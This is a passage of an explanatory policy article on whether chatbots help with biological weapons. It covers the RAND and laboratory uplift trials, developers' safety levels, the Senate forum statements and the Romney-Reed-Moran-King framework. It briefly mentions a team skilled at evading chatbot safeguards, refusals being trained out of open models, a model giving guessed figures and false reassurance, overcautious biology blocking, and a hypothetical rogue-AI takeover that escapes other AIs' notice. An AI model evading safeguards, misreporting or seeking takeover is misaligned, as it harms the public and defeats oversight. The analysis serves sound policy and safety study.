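Teams with a chatbot scored an average of 0.22 points lower on viability than internet-only teams, with a p-value of 0.64. A p-value is the chance of a gap at least this large if the chatbots made no difference, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. The operational advantage that Casagrande had described appears only for LLM A, at 0.88 points (p = 0.14). With both chatbots combined, it shrinks to 0.31 points (p = 0.41). Comparing each LLM A team only with the internet-only team in the same scenario lowers the p-value to about 0.10, which is still not significant.

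RAND doesn't discuss Casagrande's account, so any explanation for the difference is a guess. Gryphon supplied two of the eight judges, and Casagrande probably knew some of the scores before RAND finished its analysis. He may also have meant "significantly" in the everyday sense of "a good deal". The published study doesn't support the advantage he described to the senators.

The published result is also weak evidence in the other direction. Mouton and colleagues estimated that the study could detect a difference of about one point, and that confirming a difference of 0.22 would take ten times as many teams. Differences between teams seem to have mattered more than the chatbots. Two extra teams with operational experience but little knowledge of biology or AI had access to chatbots, and their plans scored lowest and third-lowest of the fifteen. Another extra team, skilled at getting around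 chatbots' safeguards, scored highest, but it got its ideas mainly from academic papers. Fewer judges scored its plan, and they did so without the group discussion that lowered most other scores.

The safeguards also make the result harder to interpret. LLM A refused many detailed questions, and its users went back to Google. RAND did not test a model without safeguards, so the study provides little evidence about an altered open-weight model of the kind Tristan Harris had described in September.

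Debriefings showed that users judged their own uplift poorly. One LLM B team said the chatbot had given it the information it needed, but the team received the lowest viability score of the twelve core teams. An LLM A team was encouraged that its chatbot had helped it find a dangerous toxin, but Wikipedia and public health websites already discuss that toxin.

Matthew Walsh, in an article for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* on the limits of such studies, noted that RAND had publicly concluded that large language models "do not increase the risk" of a biological attack by a non-state actor. Walsh (2024) was right to single out this claim, since a study of twelve teams can't establish it. Mouton and colleagues are more careful in the report's last pages, where they write that their results "do not and could not disprove the existence of risk". No team produced a plan good enough to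 carry out, with or without a chatbot. That may mean the chatbots were weak, or that planning such an attack is very hard. RAND found only 36 attacks with biological weapons among 209,706 terrorist attacks over fifty years, or about one in 5,800.

### The forecast and the safeguards of 2025

Casagrande had two possible explanations for the lack of an advantage in biology: either the models made too many mistakes to support a long scientific project, or the teams didn't know how to use them well. He expected both problems to fade and thought that, unless someone intervened, "next year's models" would no longer make so many mistakes.

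There was little public sign of this in 2024. That year, Anthropic ran a laboratory trial with eight participants, some using a version of its model Claude and others only the internet, and found no uplift. With so few people and fairly basic tasks, the trial could hardly have settled anything. More interestingly, everyone did surprisingly well, including the people without Claude.

By mid-2025 the evidence had changed, at least in tests. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes controlled trials in which people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a bioweapon. Participants with access to the Claude 4 models, especially Claude Opus 4, scored much higher than those with only the internet, and their plans had substantially fewer critical failures. Claude had also gone from below human experts to comfortably above them on a virology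 troubleshooting test within a year.

Anthropic attributes the contrast with RAND's 2023 study to better models. That is probably most of the explanation, but Anthropic also removed the safeguards for its trial, whereas RAND's teams lost time to them. RAND might have seen part of the difference in 2023 if it had used unrestricted models.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with a stricter set of protections called AI Safety Level 3. These include classifiers, separate programs that monitor conversations in real time and block a narrow class of dangerous content. Anthropic called this a precaution. It could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training make a weapon, but it had not concluded that the model would do so.

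OpenAI made a similar move in July, when it treated ChatGPT agent, which can browse and run code for its user, as "High" for biology. By the definition BGR quoted in June, that level applies to a model that could give meaningful help to novices with basic relevant training. Fortune (2025) explained the High classification as meaning that the model can help novices create known biological or chemical threats. The system card, the safety report released with the product, makes the weaker claim that OpenAI had no "definitive evidence" of such help and chose the High safeguards anyway.

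So Casagrande correctly predicted the direction of change but expected it somewhat too early. About eighteen months after the forum, two leading developers could no longer rule out the danger he had described. That does not yet show that their models "truly aid misuse", and the planning trials share the RAND study's main weakness, which is that nobody had to carry out the plan.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

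Sceptics had made that weakness their main argument in 2023. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who has interviewed scientists from the former Soviet and American biological weapons programmes, told Semafor that each stage of the work needs different, highly trained specialists. In her view, a chatbot can't replace the tacit knowledge that people gain only by working in a laboratory. Casagrande argued in the same article that the models were improving extremely fast, which could be true even if Ben Ouagrham-Gormley is right.

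After its eight-person pilot, Anthropic wanted a larger laboratory trial and helped to pay for one through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that funded the trial with the nonprofit Sentinel Bio. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. The trial is the largest public experiment of its type, and close to what Casagrande had told the senators was missing.

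The researchers recruited 153 people near Boston with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields. The researchers randomly assigned 76 to a group that could use only the internet and 77 to a group that could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. After four hours of training in using AI, participants in both groups worked alone in a real laboratory, without instructions or a teacher, in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks.

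The five tasks stood in for the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence, but used harmless materials. Participants measured small volumes of liquid, grew human cells, assembled DNA, produced a harmless virus and measured RNA. The main outcome was completing the cell, DNA and virus tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

That is a null result, but most of the other measures favoured AI. People with AI succeeded more often in four of the five tasks. The largest gap was in growing cells, where 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without (p = 0.059). Those with AI also finished that task about six days sooner. At 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, more people succeeded with AI than without. Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about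 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. They ran this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main outcome, which they had registered in advance.

The two groups' experiences fit Casagrande's explanations from 2023 quite well. The models gave good step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but in the DNA task they often proposed wrong sequences and materials. People with AI asked for supplies sooner but were no more likely to ask for the right ones. Heavy users did no better in the cell task than light users, which suggests that access alone isn't enough. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Over the weeks, people with AI came to think it had helped them less, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

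The results on tacit knowledge are mixed. More than half of the internet-only group learned to grow cells without a teacher, though experts had expected this to be difficult because it depends on sterile technique and a trained eye. This agrees with Anthropic's eight-person pilot. Nearly everyone failed the DNA and virus tasks.

### Why developers raised their risk levels anyway

Nearly all the participants failed, although they had access to Claude Opus 4, the model for which Anthropic had introduced its stricter protections. The result is mostly consistent with Anthropic's decision, because Hong and colleagues looked for evidence that AI helps, while the developers asked whether they could rule out that it does.

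The trial had too few successes to rule out a large effect from AI. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, they calculated only a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success. For the main outcome, the 95% range for the success rate with AI runs from about a quarter of the rate without it to 2.6 times that rate. This gives little reassurance to a company deciding whether to release a model, since one successful attack could do enormous harm. The developers had in effect voluntarily accepted the burden of proof that Max Tegmark wanted regulators to impose.

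The trial also left out people the developers worry about, such as attackers who are better at using AI than these students, have some laboratory training, or work in a group. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate, partly because specialised biology tools had improved since the summer of 2025. But they also simplified some tasks and supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to find. The trial's success rates may therefore be too high or too low for a real attack.

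The trial is evidence against the stronger claims. If mid-2025 models had turned beginners into competent virologists, even this trial would very likely have shown it. The raised risk levels are not independent evidence of uplift, because a company that adopts safeguards when it "can't rule out" a danger does so before it knows whether the danger is real.

Caution also hinders legitimate users. In August 2026, Anthropic made Claude Fable 5 block about 85% fewer biology requests because it had been blocking too many harmless ones, according to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). Anthropic kept the blocks on work with both peaceful and harmful uses, such as virology and toxicology.

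### The system cards of 2026

By 2026 Anthropic had divided the risk into two levels. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use a known chemical or biological weapon. It reaches CB-2, which concerns new weapons, if it could replace one of the few world-leading specialists a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit. Casagrande's forecast was mainly about the CB-1 kind of help.

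Anthropic now treats CB-1 as met, though with some uncertainty. The summary of its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September, states that the model has CB-1 capabilities. Later, the company writes that it is hard to be fully confident, that it has "conservatively" treated earlier models this way, and that the test results suggest the model "may" cross the threshold. On a virology test with images, Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58, against an average of 0.22 for human experts. Anthropic also plans to drop an older automated test because it doubts that a good score means the resulting design would work biologically. Casagrande described the same gap between a correct answer and a real result in 2023.

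His prediction about mistakes has held up less well. Almost three years after the forum, Anthropic's reviewers found that Mythos 5.1 still made scale errors of a factor of ten or more, gave figures that turned out to be guesses, and reassured users about practical obstacles until someone challenged it. Users who knew enough to challenge it caught the errors, and the others carried them forward. That would also help explain the result for novices in the laboratory trial, because the people who have the most to gain from a chatbot are the least able to notice its mistakes.

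Concern has therefore moved towards skilled users. In June 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 fell short of CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It thought that, without safeguards, Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In September Anthropic announced that it had blocked scientists whose use of Claude could support biological weapons development (CBS News, *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons development*). The blocked accounts show that trained people may seek this kind of help, but not how much they would have gained from it.

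The experts who tested Mythos 5.1 disagreed about its value. On a scale from 0 to 4, biologists gave it a median score of 2, meaning its advice saves an expert meaningful time. Two chemists thought it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0. No one has yet given any of these models a 4, the level of a world-leading expert. In another exercise, teams with the model had 16 hours to plan a defence of crops against an engineered disease. Graders couldn't reliably tell the plans of plant disease specialists from those of general microbiologists. This suggests the model narrowed the gap, but every team had it, so the exercise doesn't show how large the gap would have been without it.

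Mythos 5.2 followed in November. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong biology safeguards, while biomedical organisations must apply for access to Mythos. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the biology results from Mythos's system card. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 days for reports written with an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5. In one scenario, 13 of 16 participants thought they could not have done the task in the time without Mythos. However, no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The participants may also have misjudged how much the model helped, as some of RAND's teams had badly misjudged their own chatbots.

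Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed that the model was below CB-2, but wanted to know what result would have put it above. He was not convinced that these methods would catch a sudden jump in ability before it happened. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, also lists an updated threshold for new weapons. MCNAIR, an outside group that reviewed the September decision, urged Anthropic to run larger tests with people and to let third parties make independent risk assessments. The largest public laboratory trial with people is still the one from the summer of 2025, and its participants used models that are now more than a year out of date.

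## The December Dispute over Measuring and Regulating the Risk

Schumer opened the doomsday forum by giving each participant up to thirty seconds to state a "p(doom)" and a "p(hope)". Axios' *What to know about the last Senate AI forums of this year* (2023) defines p(doom) as the probability that artificial general intelligence (AGI) proves disastrous for humanity. AGI means AI that matches or beats people at most or all mental work. One participant told Axios that the round was "kind of surreal" and that people either gave wildly different answers or declined to answer. Schumer confirmed that the subject had come up but wouldn't share his own number.

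Miller recorded a few of the answers. Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute put his p(doom) in the double digits, though he thought the exact figure hardly mattered. Hodan Omaar, an analyst at the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, gave no number and compared the risk to other unproven ones, such as physicists creating a black hole. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, rejected the question, saying doom was "a decision problem" because people will decide whether it happens.

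Russell also told Miller that a number of people had answered zero, and that these were almost exactly the people with a financial interest in AI. Nobody has published a list of the answers, so outsiders can't check this. At least two participants with an obvious interest, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic and Aleksander Mądry of OpenAI, treated catastrophe as a real possibility in their statements. The AI researcher and investor Andrew Ng, in his own statement, accused big companies of exaggerating the danger to win licensing rules that would keep out smaller rivals, and some nonprofits of exaggerating it to raise money. Both motives are plausible, but neither helps a senator judge how likely an attack is.

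Asking participants for their P(doom) was also a poor way to assess weapons risk. Someone who used a chatbot to help make a known virus could kill thousands of people without AGI, and most participants would not have counted that as doom. The written statements are more useful on weapons risk.

### Alexander Titus and the missing baseline

Alexander Titus, a scientist at the University of Southern California, had been the Pentagon's first principal director for biotechnology. He sat with Senator Young on the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB), which Congress had created. Titus had spoken to many of the people testing whether chatbots could help with biological weapons. Every assessment he had seen found that the chatbots could gather useful information, and each time he asked the testers how much of it was already on the internet. Titus (2023), in *Written statement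 of Alexander J. Titus*, told the senators that "to my knowledge" nobody had made that comparison.

RAND had in fact made one, but its results were still unpublished, so Titus was right about the evidence that senators could look up.

Titus suggested that researchers check how easily people can find a chatbot's answers elsewhere online. For biological design tools, they could check whether a tool produces completely new sequences or only improves existing ones. They could also compare AI-generated sequences with ones designed by human experts to see which more easily get past synthesis screening, the checks that makers of synthetic DNA and RNA run on orders and customers. Titus wanted companies to strengthen that screening anyway, because a sequence on a computer can't cause harm until someone makes the physical DNA or RNA.

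By one of Titus's standards, a model would give evidence of risk if it generated a pathogen with a trait unseen in nature, "as validated with experimental models". This standard is awkward because validating such a design means building the pathogen, or at least something close to it. A government that waited for this proof would be asking a laboratory to create the kind of pathogen it feared. Researchers can reduce the problem by testing harmless microbes, but then people have to argue about whether the results apply to dangerous ones.

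Titus also wanted separate rules for chatbots and design tools, which makes sense. A company can train its chatbot to refuse dangerous questions and can monitor conversations. Neither measure does much about a design tool that a scientist runs on a laboratory computer. However, a chatbot that can run software might operate the design tool for a user who doesn't know how, so the rules would also need to cover the two used together.

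Titus's last argument was that overreacting could itself do harm. He described a doomsday scenario "rarely discussed" in public, in which fear leads to needless limits on AI in biotechnology. People then die because drug development slows, and go hungry because food production stops improving. He wanted economists, doctors, drug developers and ethicists to help weigh these harms alongside AI developers and biosecurity specialists.

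This is a good argument against broad restrictions on AI in biology, but a weaker one against narrow measures such as the DNA screening that Titus supported. Waiting for good baselines also has drawbacks, because the studies are slow and the models they test are soon out of date. Titus warned about underreacting too, and he wrote that nobody can prove an absence of risk. He didn't ask Congress to wait for certainty.

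### Andrew Ng on laboratories, motors and cures

Ng thought the main obstacle to making a biological weapon was laboratory work. He wrote that ChatGPT can tell you to win an Olympic medal by finding a good coach and training hard, but winning one remains very difficult. Most of the biologists he had asked seemed to think that making a bioweapon would be hard even with AI.

Ng's comparison is flawed because athletes compete for a fixed number of gold medals, so better coaching for everyone doesn't produce more winners. An attacker doesn't have to beat anyone, so if AI made everybody somewhat better at laboratory work, the number of people able to make a weapon could rise. The later laboratory trial gives Ng's underlying claim some support, since nearly all the novices failed with or without AI.

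Ng's main policy argument was that governments should regulate applications of AI, not the technology itself. *AI is a General Purpose Technology with numerous beneficial uses* compares AI models to electric motors, which can drive machinery in a bioweapons laboratory whether they have two horsepower or a hundred. Ng argued that it would be silly to regulate big motors, so governments regulate medical devices, biological products and weapons instead. He was objecting to President Biden's executive order, which used the amount of computation needed to train a model to decide whether its developer had to report it.

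Ng is most clearly right about biological design tools, which can be dangerous even when they are small. Biden's order partly addressed this by setting a threshold a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

Weapons are a hard case for the rest of Ng's argument. A carmaker will submit its cars for inspection because it wants to sell them, but nobody submits a bioweapon, and making one is already a crime. Any new rule has to act earlier, on the DNA, the laboratory or the model. Ng partly accepted this. He wanted experts to list the steps an attacker would need, so that "reasonable regulations" could block some of them. If one of those steps turns out to be getting advice from a powerful model, his method would support a rule on models that conflicts with his own principle.

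He also proposed heavier duties for AI products with more users. That works for misinformation, since a system used by 100 million people can do more damage than one used by a hundred. It works less well for weapons, where a single capable user is enough to cause the harm.

Ng's most original idea was an early warning. Drug companies have far more money and skill than terrorists, so AI should help them first. If it becomes easy to create harmful organisms, we should already have seen drug companies producing many new cures quickly and cheaply. There are a few reasons to doubt this. A cure has to pass years of clinical trials, so the signal may come late. An attacker who copies a known virus doesn't need to invent anything. It may also be easier to design something harmful than something that is both safe and effective. Russell (2023), in *Written Statement of Stuart Russell*, gave the senators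 an example: researchers had trivially repurposed a drug-discovery system to propose thousands of new, highly toxic compounds. No flood of cheap cures had come first. (The compounds were only proposals on a computer, which leaves Ng's point about laboratory work intact.)

### Ng's one-in-ten-million estimate

Ng complained that most arguments for extinction amount to "it could happen". He wanted people to list the steps that a catastrophe needs, estimate the probability of each, and multiply. His worked example was an AI takeover that kills everyone within 100 years:

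- A leading AI system goes rogue and picks a goal that involves wiping out humanity (0.1%).
- The other leading AI systems fail to notice it and raise the alarm or stop it (1%).
- The rogue system gains the means to kill everyone, perhaps through nuclear weapons (1%).

Multiplying these gives 1 in 10 million per century, or about one extinction every billion years. Ng called the calculation hypothetical and his assumptions debatable, but he believed the risk was "vanishingly small".

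The answer depends heavily on the inputs, as a few invented alternatives show:

| Assumption | Calculation | Chance per century |
|---|---|---|
| Ng's figures | 0.1% × 1% × 1% | 1 in 10 million |
| Every step at 10% | 10% × 10% × 10% | 1 in 1,000 |
| Later steps more likely once the first has happened | 0.1% × 50% × 10% | 1 in 20,000 |
| Ten independent routes, each with Ng's figures | 10 × (1 in 10 million) | about 1 in 1 million |
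| Ten independent routes, every step at 10% | 10 × (1 in 1,000) | about 1 in 100 |

The third row matters most because it concerns the method, not just how pessimistic someone is. Multiplying the figures works only if each one is the chance of a step *given that the earlier steps have already happened*. Suppose the leading systems share training methods, and a flaw in those methods makes one of them go rogue. The others may well have the same flaw, so 1% is far too low for the chance that they fail to help. A system that has already escaped notice is probably also capable, which raises the third figure.

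The method can also lower the estimate without anyone intending it. If you split a story into ten steps and give each of them even odds, you get about 1 in 1,000, even though you never called any step unlikely. The exercise still has some use because it forces people to say which step they disagree about, which the p(doom) round did not do.

Ng's figures were for takeover only. He suggested the same exercise for bioweapons but gave no numbers, so 1 in 10 million is not his estimate of an AI-assisted attack. That calculation would also have to include the number of people who try. Suppose 1,000 people attempt a biological attack over a century and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success. The chance of at least one success is then about 10%. If AI doubles each person's chance, the overall chance rises to about 18%. These numbers are invented too. Success here also requires much less than extinction,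 so the calculation would leave out Ng's third step, which he thought very hard even for a future AI.

Ng wanted the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Department of Energy and other agencies to have enough money to hire AI engineers and do this work properly. Congress could adopt his proposal without deciding whether he or Russell was right about the danger.

### Martin Casado and Hodan Omaar on alarmism

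Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, argued that people were predicting the end of humanity with "minimal or no data", and that this could lead to bad regulation. He did not name a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon in his statement. His complaint about data was fair for some claims about extinction but less fair for biology, where Casagrande had test results to report, even if he lacked a proper baseline.

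Casado (2023) mostly defended open source in *The Greatest Technological Risks in the AI Era*. He argued that limits on open AI would make software less secure, because fewer people would look for its flaws. He said they would also shut out academics who can't afford to build large models, and leave a few big companies in control. He added that stifling American AI would help China. These are real drawbacks, and academic safety researchers do rely on open models. But his security argument has the same weakness as Mark Surman's at the sixth forum, since public scrutiny does little against deliberate misuse.

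Casado supported his case by wrongly claiming that AI companies had "now solved" the black box problem, which is that people can't explain how a model reaches its conclusions. Kaplan, whose company had many people working on this, wrote in a statement for the same forum that working out what happens inside these models was "a very difficult problem". The black box problem matters for weapons risk because developers who could read a model's knowledge directly wouldn't need to ask it thousands of questions to find out what an attacker could learn from it.

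Attendees told Miller that the group quickly rejected the idea that warnings about AI were a ploy for regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules to suit themselves. That doesn't settle Casado's practical point, because a licensing system could favour large companies even if everyone who proposed it was sincere.

Omaar (2023) was more moderate and didn't discuss open source. She objected to the phrase "God-like AI" and compared the fears around it to some people's fears that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, might create a black hole and destroy the Earth. Those fears were wrong, and stopping the research would have been a mistake. But Omaar wrote that policymakers can't tell which experts are right about AGI and so have to deal with the possible risks.

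The comparison is weaker than it looks, because physicists had well-tested theories for working out what the collider might do, whereas Omaar herself described AI safety research as nascent. She also wrongly tied weapons risks to God-like AI. Her example of the misuse it might make possible was a malicious person getting a language model to reveal how to design new pathogens, but an ordinary chatbot or design tool could be enough for that. Less advanced AI could also be enough for her nuclear example, in which AI upsets the balance of deterrence by finding an enemy's retaliatory forces.

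Omaar proposed an institute modelled on the search for extraterrestrial life. It would define AGI, test for signs of it, and plan what to do if someone built it. An institute focused on AGI might miss a much less general model that was very good at virology.

### Making developers prove safety

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, argued in *Written Statement of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023) that a potentially dangerous system should be presumed unsafe until its developer shows otherwise, as with a new drug. Developers would have to do this both before full training and before release. Max Tegmark had also wanted to put the burden of proof on developers in October. Bengio thought this would also give companies a strong reason to invest in safety research, whereas a government that had to find the problems itself would always be trying to catch up.

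The comparison with drugs is limited because a drug company can recruit patients with the disease and count how many get better or worse, while nobody can recruit real terrorists for a trial. Evidence about weapons will therefore always come from substitutes such as students or red-teamers. Ng would add that no one can prove a negative. Bengio asked for scientific evidence that a system is "sufficiently safe", which is less than proof, and for several layers of defence in case the evidence is wrong. His standard depends on the meaning of "sufficiently", which he didn't define for weapons.

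Bengio wanted a regulator, rather than a company's chief executive, to decide whether a powerful model could be open-sourced. Mark Zuckerberg had made that decision for Llama 2. "Governments know where uranium is", Bengio wrote, and they must know where the most advanced models are too. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody knows where all the copies are. Bengio also took the danger of concentrated power seriously, and suggested several nonprofit laboratories, funded by different democracies, that would share information. This would give some protection against one company or government dominating AI, but would do little for the startups Casado had in mind.

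Bengio noted that an AI able to design a lethal, highly transmissible virus would be very dangerous even if it were bad at everything else. But he also wanted to use computing power as the first sign of danger, reasoning that regulators could probably control low-compute systems less tightly. A specialised virus-design tool might use little compute and so face looser controls. Ng's complaint about horsepower applies here, and a rule for biology would need some other trigger, such as the data a model was trained on or what it can do.

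Russell largely agreed with Bengio about the burden of proof, and pointed out that governments already regulate nuclear power, aviation and medicines this way. He said more about biology, citing the drug-discovery system and a study with MIT students that showed how easily people could get detailed advice on creating pathogens from chatbots, despite their guardrails. The study had no comparison group without chatbots, so it has the gap that Titus described.

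Russell admitted that "safe" was too vague to enforce, so he proposed some "red lines", behaviours that developers would have to prove their systems will not show. His examples were systems copying themselves or breaking into other computers, revealing classified information that matters to national security, and defaming real people. None mentions weapons. The rule on classified information might cover help with a nuclear bomb, since governments keep the designs secret, but it would cover little in biology, where scientists publish most of their methods. Russell did say that his list was a minimum and that a system could meet it and still cause harm.

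For open-source models, he wanted every copy to register itself and to contain code that lets a regulator switch it off. It is hard to see how this would work against the people it is meant for, since anyone able to remove a model's safeguards could probably remove that code too.

Bourgon was mainly worried about AI systems that nobody can control. In *Written statement*, Bourgon (2023) asked for a new federal office with the power to license the most advanced models, and for an international coalition that would hold off on building smarter-than-human AI until scientists agreed it was safe. Until that office existed, companies would have to test their models for dangerous capabilities and report the results to the new AI Safety Institute in the Commerce Department. The institute could halt a project if the results revealed a national security emergency.

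These interim steps suit weapons risk better than his larger plan does, because they don't depend on agreement about superintelligence. Bourgon also noticed that Biden's order told developers to report the tests they ran, but it was unclear whether they had to run any, so a company could avoid reporting bad results by not testing. His proposal would have closed this loophole, though someone would still have to decide which results count as an emergency, and that requires the sort of baseline Titus wanted.

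### What Anthropic and OpenAI offered

Anthropic and OpenAI both described voluntary systems that tie precautions to test results. In *Written Statement for AI Insight Forum*, Kaplan (2023) explained the Responsible Scaling Policy that Anthropic had published in September. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on laboratory biosafety levels for dangerous germs, and required stronger protections for models with more potential for catastrophe. It implied that Anthropic would have to pause training of more powerful models if it couldn't provide those protections in time. Kaplan's example of deliberate misuse was terrorists or states using a model to create bioweapons.

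Kaplan wrote twice that Anthropic did not believe the systems then available posed an "imminent concern". This is consistent with what Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Senate in July, when he called AI help with biological weapons a "medium-term" risk (The Star's *US senators express bipartisan alarm about AI, focusing on biological attack* (2023)). It is slightly harder to reconcile with Casagrande's forecast for the following year, although the two did not strictly contradict each other, since Kaplan was describing the present. Still, a senator could have concluded from Kaplan's statement that there was plenty of time.

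*Statement of Aleksander Mądry* (2023) listed CBRN threats among the four catastrophic risks that OpenAI's new Preparedness team would track first, along with personalised persuasion, cybersecurity and models acting autonomously. The team would test models, forecast how the risks would develop, and set thresholds that trigger stronger security or limits on deployment. OpenAI was still writing the framework, so Mądry had no thresholds or results to show. Like Ng, he wanted to move the argument from hypothetical scenarios to measurement.

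Both companies have since made their rules on weapons more specific. Anthropic now uses one threshold for known chemical or biological weapons (CB-1) and another for new ones (CB-2). OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025, keeping biological and chemical capabilities as a tracked category and moving nuclear and radiological risks to a list for further research.

Kaplan hoped that other companies would copy Anthropic's policy and start a "race to the top". Bourgon doubted it. He thought the money at stake gave companies an almost insurmountable incentive to continue even when a model was dangerous, and that voluntary policies were too undeveloped to prevent a catastrophe. On weapons, both companies have done better than Bourgon might have predicted, since they tightened their safeguards in 2025 before they had proof of harm. But they chose the thresholds themselves, and no company can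 force a competitor to adopt its policy.

### What the participants agreed on

Schumer told reporters afterwards that the panellists had been calmer than one might expect, according to the Washington Examiner's *‘Doomsday’ artificial intelligence*. Some of this calm was about timing. Bourgon expected smarter-than-human AI to cause extinction unless researchers first learned to control it, but he wrote that present-day systems were not an existential threat. He and Kaplan could therefore agree about the risk in 2023 while disagreeing about how much the government should do before the next models arrived.

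There was also considerable agreement on the need to measure the risks. Titus wanted baselines, Ng wanted federal agencies to quantify the risks, Mądry wanted better tests and forecasts, and Bourgon wanted government funding for research into testing for dangerous capabilities. Senator Young seems to have listened. He told reporters that there were many gradations between "doomsday" and "not doomsday", and that he hoped for "a methodology for measuring the different risk levels".

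None of this appears in Schumer's closing text. Schumer (2023), in *Senator Schumer Closing Statement*, listed four points on which he thought everyone could agree:

- AI can be used for good or ill, and has both immediate and long-term risks.
- Competition among open-source developers could improve safety, but only if the leading companies become more open.
- The government must create and enforce guardrails to prevent a race to the bottom.
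- Research on alignment, which is the problem of making AI do what people intend, reduces existential risk, and the federal government should help it along.

He named no weapon, although he had asked about a deadly new pathogen in his opening text. His examples of short-term risk were bias and misinformation. It is also doubtful that everyone agreed. The second point is close to Casado's position and is hard to reconcile with the views of Bengio and Russell, who both thought that open release of powerful models made misuse easier. The fourth helps only partly with weapons, because someone can retrain a well-aligned model to help with an attack.

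The AI Working Group published its roadmap and some accompanying material the following May. Roll Call's *Downplaying AI's existential risks is a fatal error, some say* (2024) found only one mention of existential risk in them, a note that some participants in one briefing were "quite concerned" about severe harm while others were more optimistic. The four senators gave more weight to measurement, and in the roadmap they favoured rules based on what a model can do.

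## The Romney, Reed, Moran and King Plan for Extreme AI Risks

A month before the roadmap came out, four senators outside the AI Working Group sent its members a much more specific plan. They were Mitt Romney of Utah and Jerry Moran of Kansas, both Republicans, Jack Reed, a Democrat from Rhode Island, and Angus King, an independent from Maine. In their letter of 16 April 2024 to Schumer, Rounds, Heinrich and Young, they argued that any broad AI law should also guard against catastrophic risks from biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear weapons, and they attached a two-page framework for doing so (Office of Senator Jack Reed, 2024).

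### Which models the framework covered

The plan covered models that met two conditions. The developer had to have used more than 10²⁶ operations (single steps of arithmetic) to train the model, a threshold the senators took from President Biden's executive order. The model also had to be either general-purpose or intended for bioengineering, chemical engineering, cybersecurity or nuclear development. Any large chatbot is general-purpose, so in practice the training threshold mostly determined which models the plan covered.

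A data centre that performs 10²⁰ operations per second would need about 12 days at full speed to reach the threshold, or a month at a more realistic 40% of full speed. *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, a press release from Reed's office, describes the covered models as "still yet to be developed". Training the largest Llama 3 model, which Meta released that July, took only 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations by Meta's figures.

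### One model from training to release

Suppose a company wants to train a chatbot with 3 × 10²⁶ operations on rented cloud computers and then publish its weights. The cloud provider would have to check who the customer is, especially if the customer is foreign, and report the large order to a federal oversight body. The company would notify the same body before training starts. During development, it would have to build in safeguards against the four threats and protect the weights from leaks and theft. The framework doesn't specify the safeguards, but removing some virology papers from the training data might be one.

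The company needs a licence before it releases the chatbot. Suppose the chatbot refuses dangerous questions, but gives good advice on growing a virus once someone has trained the refusals out of it. The oversight body could reject open release and license the model only for vetted customers or limited public use. If the risk were low, it could let the company publish the weights. The evaluation would consider only the four threats, so a chatbot could get a licence even if it gave bad tax advice.

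The framework leaves open whether evaluators should test the model with its refusals removed, and the answer would probably decide this case. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Malo Bourgon's organisation, raised this point in its formal comments, advising that any model with public weights be treated as if it had no safety training (MIRI, 2024).

The senators offered four options for the oversight body:

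- A new interagency body modelled on the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign investments for security risks.
- The Commerce Department, which includes NIST and the bureau that handles export controls.
- The Energy Department, which runs the national laboratories and has long experience with classified nuclear information.
- A new agency.

Whichever they chose, it would need AI engineers as well as specialists in biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear security.

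### The December 2024 bill

The four senators turned the framework into the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, which Romney introduced on 19 December. Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, joined them as a sponsor.

| | Framework, April 2024 | Bill, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Threats | Biological, chemical, cyber, nuclear | The same, plus radiological |
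| Models | Over 10²⁶ operations, and either general-purpose or for certain technical fields | Almost the same, if people in the United States can use them |
| Oversight | Four options | A new AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department |
| Computing hardware | Sellers vet customers and report large orders | Sellers vet foreign customers; owners report very large data centres |
| Before training | Developer notifies the oversight body | No explicit duty to notify |
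| Before release | Tiered licence | Developer runs a federal test, and the office may then review the model |

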